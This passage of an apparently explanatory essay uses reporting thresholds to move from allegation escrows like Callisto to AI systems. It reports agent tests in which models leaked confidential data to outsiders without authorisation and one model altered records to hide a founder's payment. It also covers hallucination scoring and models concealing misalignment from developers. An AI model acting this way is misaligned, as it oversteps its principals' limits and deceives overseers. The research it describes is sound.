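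The authority also needs to know what base rate each reporter assumed. A clerk who believes that one salesman in ten is crooked can report a 10% suspicion of any salesman without having seen anything, and two such reports together provide no evidence. It therefore helps to ask reporters what they saw as well as how sure they are.

### Holding a report until another arrives

Two weak reports can be combined only if both people make them, and each would rather not go first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) gives two reasons why the first accuser is worse off. The accused can attack a lone accuser's credibility, and a lone accuser may not be sure that what happened was wrong. For example, a student may wonder whether a professor's lingering hug crossed a line, and feel differently after learning that other students objected too.

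Their remedy is an *allegation escrow*, run by an intermediary who keeps each complaint secret until a set number of people have accused the same person, and then files all the complaints together. Complainants don't know whether anyone has accused the person before them. This makes their accounts better evidence, because they can't copy an accusation they haven't heard, though two people with a grudge could still agree to accuse someone together. Anyone who doesn't want to wait can still complain directly.

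The effect on the clerk's threshold can be large even without a reward. Suppose the clerk values exposing a real fraud at $30,000, and $500 of the $10,000 cost is the time it takes to write the report. The rest comes only if the firm learns of it. Without an escrow, the clerk reports from 33% confidence. Now suppose there is an escrow, and a second report arrives half the time if the salesman is crooked and 5% of the time if he isn't. The deposit is then worth

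0.5p(30,000 − 9,500) − 0.05(1 − p)(9,500) − 500

which is positive above about 9%. A reward would have to be about $80,000 to lower the clerk's threshold that far, and it might weaken the clerk's other reasons for reporting.

The drawback is that a clerk who is between 33% and 47% confident, and who would have reported directly, now also prefers the escrow, where half of the true reports are never released. The authority can't learn from the lack of a second report either, because it doesn't know about the first. If it did, the lack of a second report would lower a 10% suspicion to about 5.5%.

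Ayres and Unkovic simulated this trade-off for professors who harass between one and four students. Their main case assumes that 10% of victims would complain at once, and that 20% of the others would complain after someone else did. With an escrow, 5% of those who would have complained at once would use it instead, and so would 15% of those who would have stayed silent. These numbers came from informally asking professors and students, so the results are only illustrative.

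| | No escrow | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Harassers investigated, 10% of victims complain at once | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Harassers investigated, 70% of victims complain at once | 94.6% | 93.8% |

In the main case, about 74% of the deposited complaints were never matched. Requiring three complaints instead of two raised that to 97%. Professors who harassed only one student were slightly safer with the escrow, because the only complaint against them might never be released. The benefit disappeared if about 30% of the people who would have complained immediately used the escrow instead.

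An escrow suits wrongs that people rarely report and that several people have separately witnessed. Ayres and Unkovic also suggest it for whistleblowing and even for suspicions, such as when several friends each half-believe that someone's husband is having an affair. The False Claims Act works against this idea because it pays only the first person to file. That encourages speed but gives a second witness no financial reason to back up the first.

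The number of matching complaints to require depends on how many people could complain. Two independent complaints are striking when they concern one salesman, but not when they concern a drug that a million people take. For side effects, Ayres and Unkovic suggest a trigger of perhaps 10,000 reports, about the number regulators had received when doctors began to publicise their concerns about the diabetes drug Avandia.

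Escrows also need enough users. Before graduation in 2004, 773 people at Yale entered 5,143 secret crushes into a dating escrow, which found 856 couples. Nebraska set up an escrow for lawsuits that would reveal settlement offers only if the two sides' figures overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled, apparently because the other side usually hadn't made an offer.

### Callisto

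The best-known escrow for accusations is Callisto, a US non-profit that let students record a sexual assault online. Students could keep the record private, send it to their college, or have the college notified only if someone else named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students entered 30.1% of completed records into the matching system and sent 13.7% to the college. Many students who wouldn't accuse someone alone were apparently willing to do so if someone else had named the same person, though some may have both used the matching system and sent their record to the college.

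Callisto's system had matched 10% of the entries since 2015, and 15% in that academic year. According to the report, survivors who visited the website were also six times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the website caused the difference, because people already thinking about reporting are more likely to visit.

A later version, Callisto Vault, made coming forward even easier. It asked only for the state where the assault happened, a way to identify the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle, and the user's contact details. After a match, a lawyer contacted each user separately, and the college heard nothing unless a user chose to act. Users therefore knew about the match before they had to decide whether to act. In the clerk's case, a second report would raise a 10% suspicion to about 53%, well above the 33% at which the clerk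 would report without a reward.

Callisto published a statement by a student whose report had matched others. The student couldn't face reporting an assault for months after it happened in 2022, but said they would have reported it at once if they had learned that the same person had harmed others. Callisto Vault became available nearly two years later, and the match came within months. The students who had named this person had each wanted to report, and they brought a case together. This is one account, which Callisto published while appealing for money, but *A Terrible Human Problem* (Doleac, 2026) gives the same two reasons why matching should work: independent reports make each other more credible, and people may be more willing to report if it could stop a repeat offender.

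Sources give different figures for how often the system found a match. Callisto reports matches for 15% of entries in a two-year pilot, including matches between students on different campuses. Dordulian's *Callisto*, a law firm's blog post, gives a rate of about one in 40 users. The two figures may cover different periods, and the first counts entries while the second counts people, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

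Even a 15% match rate implies that few victims used the system. Callisto says that repeat offenders commit 90% of campus assaults and average six each. If that is right, and victims decide independently whether to make an entry, a 15% match rate means that fewer than 4% of victims made one. Doubling that share would nearly double the match rate, to about 28%. Callisto acknowledges that research on repeat offenders is limited. If they are rarer than it believes, more victims must have used the system to produce the same number of matches. Its measures for the pilot count matches but don't track what happened to the people named in them.

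Ryan (October 2026), a member of Callisto's board, wrote in *On Cornell, the culture of impunity, a solution that worked* that the organisation had shut down its reporting portal and would close for good without a large donation within a month. An earlier funding crisis had also interrupted the service, which Callisto later restored. Interruptions are especially damaging to an escrow, because the second report may come years after the first. A government agency could offer steadier funding, but people who distrust the agency might not want it to hold their reports.

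## AI systems as reporters

The students who used Callisto had a lot to lose by speaking up. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the cost C of answering a question is close to zero. The confidence at which it should answer therefore depends only on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

Most tests of language models penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank, so the break-even confidence is zero and every guess is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this scoring is why models still state plausible falsehoods after developers have trained them to be more reliable.

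Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). Putting C = 0, R = 1 and F = t/(1−t) into the break-even formula gives

p* = F / (R + F) = [t/(1−t)] / [1/(1−t)] = t

so answering pays only when the model's confidence is above the target.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
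|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state how confident a model should be before it answers. Otherwise a bold model scores best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty, so no single model can be best under both.

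Other versions of the rule have the same threshold but a weaker incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so R + F is always 1. In the original rule, R + F is 1/(1−t), or 10 at a 90% target. A model that answers at 80% confidence against that target loses an average of 0.1 points under the 2026 rule and 1 point under the original.

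### Whether models follow a stated target

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by telling them that a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost a set number of points, which varied from 0.1 to 100. The penalty's size hardly changed how often the models answered or their stated confidence. With a 100-point penalty, answering gains points on average only above 99% confidence. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on a very hard exam averaged 67%, and an answer at that confidence would lose about 32 points on average.

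The researchers then applied the break-even rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. At high penalties, this improved all ten models' exam scores, but they remained below zero, the score for never answering, because the models' stated confidence was far too high.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on the same 500 questions. Half the prompts had an extra line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Moon also tried setting the threshold outside the model, after using questions with known answers to correct the model's estimate of whether it was right.

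| Share of questions the models declined | No target | 50% target | 75% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Target stated, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Threshold applied outside the model | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

Adding the extra line changed the models' behaviour greatly, but changing the target had almost no effect. Without the line, models answered slightly more often when the target was stricter. On up to 40% of questions, depending on the model, they declined at one target and then answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. The professionals who reported child abuse were similarly inconsistent, since their thresholds changed when researchers asked about them differently.

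Larger models may do better. Moon describes a 2026 follow-up by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more questions as the target rose, although at targets of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by never answering. The models in the Wang study may have responded less because their instructions gave only the penalty, so they had to work out the threshold themselves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also finds a partial response. In its fitted model, one extra percentage point of internal confidence offset about 1.5 points of the instructed threshold, so confident models answered too readily.

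*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models ignored penalties stated in a prompt, but that training a model with those penalties changed when it declined to answer. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than a single model trained to adjust to any penalty.

Moon tried to train one small model to follow targets of 50% and 90%. The model should have answered more questions at lower targets, but at a 30% target, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, compared with 31% at 50%. Training on four targets corrected the order, but the behavior was easily disrupted. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made the model answer 93% of questions at a 75% target, where it had previously declined nearly all of them.

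For now, it seems safer to ask a model for its confidence and apply the threshold outside the model. But any correction to the model's stated confidence has to be based on similar cases. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure facts, the result at a 75% target was worse than never answering.

### Reports that nobody requested

Language models also work as *agents*, which can read files, send emails and run programs with little supervision. An agent that finds signs of fraud in a company's files is in much the same position as the wheelchair clerk, except that it doesn't risk being shunned by colleagues.

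*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* describes tests in which agents came across staged misconduct while doing another task. The researchers counted a case as whistleblowing if the agent told an outside party, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families. A prompt encouraging the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did giving the agent more tools and a detailed workflow.

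None of these changes made the misconduct more or less likely to be real. The extra tools may have lowered the reporting rate for a good reason, if they gave the agent a less drastic option. But a busier agent has no obvious reason to need stronger evidence before reporting.

Anthropic ran similar tests with Petri, its automated auditing tool. It gave agents routine work, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. An AI judge then scored each conversation for whistleblowing from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly lower, and GPT-5 about 0.25. An average of 0.8 doesn't mean that Opus 4.1 blew the whistle in 80% of runs. Scores fell most when the instructions no longer gave the agent freedom to act on its own, and GPT-5's fell below 0.05. They also fell when the company's leaders weren't involved in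 the wrongdoing.

Some agents tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. As with curl's minor flaws, a confidence threshold wouldn't have stopped these reports, because the facts weren't in doubt. Anthropic suggests the models may be following familiar story patterns more than trying to reduce harm.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a harder case. The agent works for a fictional AI company that is about to announce that its new model resists a certain attack. The agent finds an older test in which the model failed at a tenth of the claimed level. Leaders tell the agent they have looked into the matter and are satisfied. The table counts the runs in which the agent itself then sent confidential information outside the company.

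| Developer | Models tested | Runs | Runs with an outside disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Google | 3 | 60 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| xAI and Moonshot AI | 2 | 40 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, at three runs in 20. With so few runs, its true rate could be from about 5% to 36%, and a model with none in 20 could have a rate of up to 16%. The researchers also refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.7 and one Google model, so the table can't be used to rank developers. It also can't show that newer models report less than the ones in the Petri tests, because the scenario and the scoring were different.

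In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't email the outside auditors, so it gave a junior employee the evidence, told her which outside channel she could use and helped her word the message. It also warned her about the risk to her job. Reporting could have ended her career, a risk the agent did not share.

In another scenario, an agent's decisions varied widely from run to run. A founder who is closing down his company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide the payment from investors. GPT-5.5, running on his laptop, altered records in ways that could hide the evidence in 13 of 20 runs. In some of the other runs, it refused to send a misleading notice or disobeyed him and warned the investors.

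Developers have told their models not to report suspicions to outsiders without authorisation. OpenAI's published rules forbid a model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and under Anthropic's, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue. In effect, no level of confidence is high enough to justify an unauthorised outside report. This seems right for now, because an agent often lacks some of the relevant facts and a mistaken report can't be taken back.

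### A sanctioned channel

A rule against unauthorised reports still allows authorised ones. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI companies give the systems they use internally an official reporting channel and train them to use it. As AI takes over more of the research, employees may no longer know the work well enough to notice theft or a breach of safety rules. In the proposal's main example, an agent is improving some training code when it discovers that an outside account has been given access to unreleased models. It traces the change to the person it is working for. Telling that person would be a mistake, so the agent reports to the company instead.

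The draft instructions tell the agent to consider how probable and how serious the misconduct is, whether the agent lacks context that an employee would have, and how long checking would take. For example, an agent notices that someone has removed three safety tests. It checks before reporting and finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it files no report.

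The main worry is false reports. According to the proposal, AI systems may have less context and worse calibration than employees, and could send so many false reports that reviewers waste their time and miss the real ones. Even good agents are likely to cause this problem because real misconduct is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks a week, ten of which involve real misconduct. If the agents flag 90% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones, reviewers receive nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones. At half an hour per report, reviewing them would take about 12 people working full time.

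If the agent first makes the kind of check it made on the safety tests, and this clears 95% of the innocent cases and wrongly clears 5% of the real ones, reviewers would get about 59 reports, eight or nine of them true. One person could read them all in a week. This assumes that the agent doesn't repeat its first mistake when it checks. Agreement between copies of the same model is also weak corroboration. Ten copies that flag the same file may provide no more evidence than one, whereas the clerk and the receptionist had each seen something different.

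A company can't make an agent pay a deposit, but it can put the agent through thousands of staged cases with known answers, which is impossible with a clerk, and measure how often its 10% suspicions are right. The proposal recommends tests of this kind, and suggests that companies act on AI reports as little as possible until they know how reliable the reports are. Moon's trivia result suggests that here too, a correction that works on staged cases may fail on real ones.

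Reporting also burdens people other than the reporter. When an agent investigates, it slows the user's task and may use up a budget that the user pays for. To avoid alerting a guilty user, the agent may need a private workspace and a way to hide its reasoning. An agent with bad intentions could also use these, so the proposal would let the company's monitors see both the workspace and the reasoning. If those monitors already catch most misconduct, the reporting channel may add little.

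### Paying a model to report itself

In May 2025, two researchers offered AI models money to report their own misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that conflict with what their developers intended. An AI system with hidden aims might have only a slim chance of escaping human control, so it might prefer a guaranteed payment to trying to escape.

The researchers asked each model five times to state whether it was misaligned, give evidence and say how it would like them to spend its share of a $100 prize pool. The size of the share depended on how important and convincing the evidence was. Most answered that they were not misaligned. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported itself once, because prompts could make it produce biased content, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported itself all five times, listing faults such as inventing facts. The researchers judged all six reports valid but minor and split the money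 equally among them, at about $17 each.

The researchers also kept their promises to the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked for tests of its own biases, so they ran one. The model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite 68% of the time, whereas an unbiased model would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had asked them to donate its share to AI alignment research, and they did.

The offer had no penalty for a false report and almost no cost, so the break-even confidence was about zero. A model that cared only about the money would have claimed to be misaligned every time. The refusals suggest that most of the models weren't trying to maximise the payment. They may not value money, their training may have taught them to describe themselves as well behaved, or they may have answered the question honestly. A system that was hiding something might also refuse because it expected its developer to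 retrain it after a confession, and $17 is a small reward for that.

Paying for convincing evidence could also teach models to write persuasive confessions instead of accurate ones, and researchers might then miss a real warning among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this problem in one of its reports.

It is doubtful whether money is a reward for a model at all. R belongs in the formula only if the reporter values it, and a model's request for a donation may just be the kind of answer its training makes likely. The $100 may also have had little effect because it was only promised in a prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that penalties had little effect when described in a prompt but did have an effect when applied in training. The $100 experiment had no comparison group without a prize, so it can't show whether the money made any difference. A simple test would be to send the same request with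 prizes of $0, $100 and $10,000 and see whether the number of reports changes.
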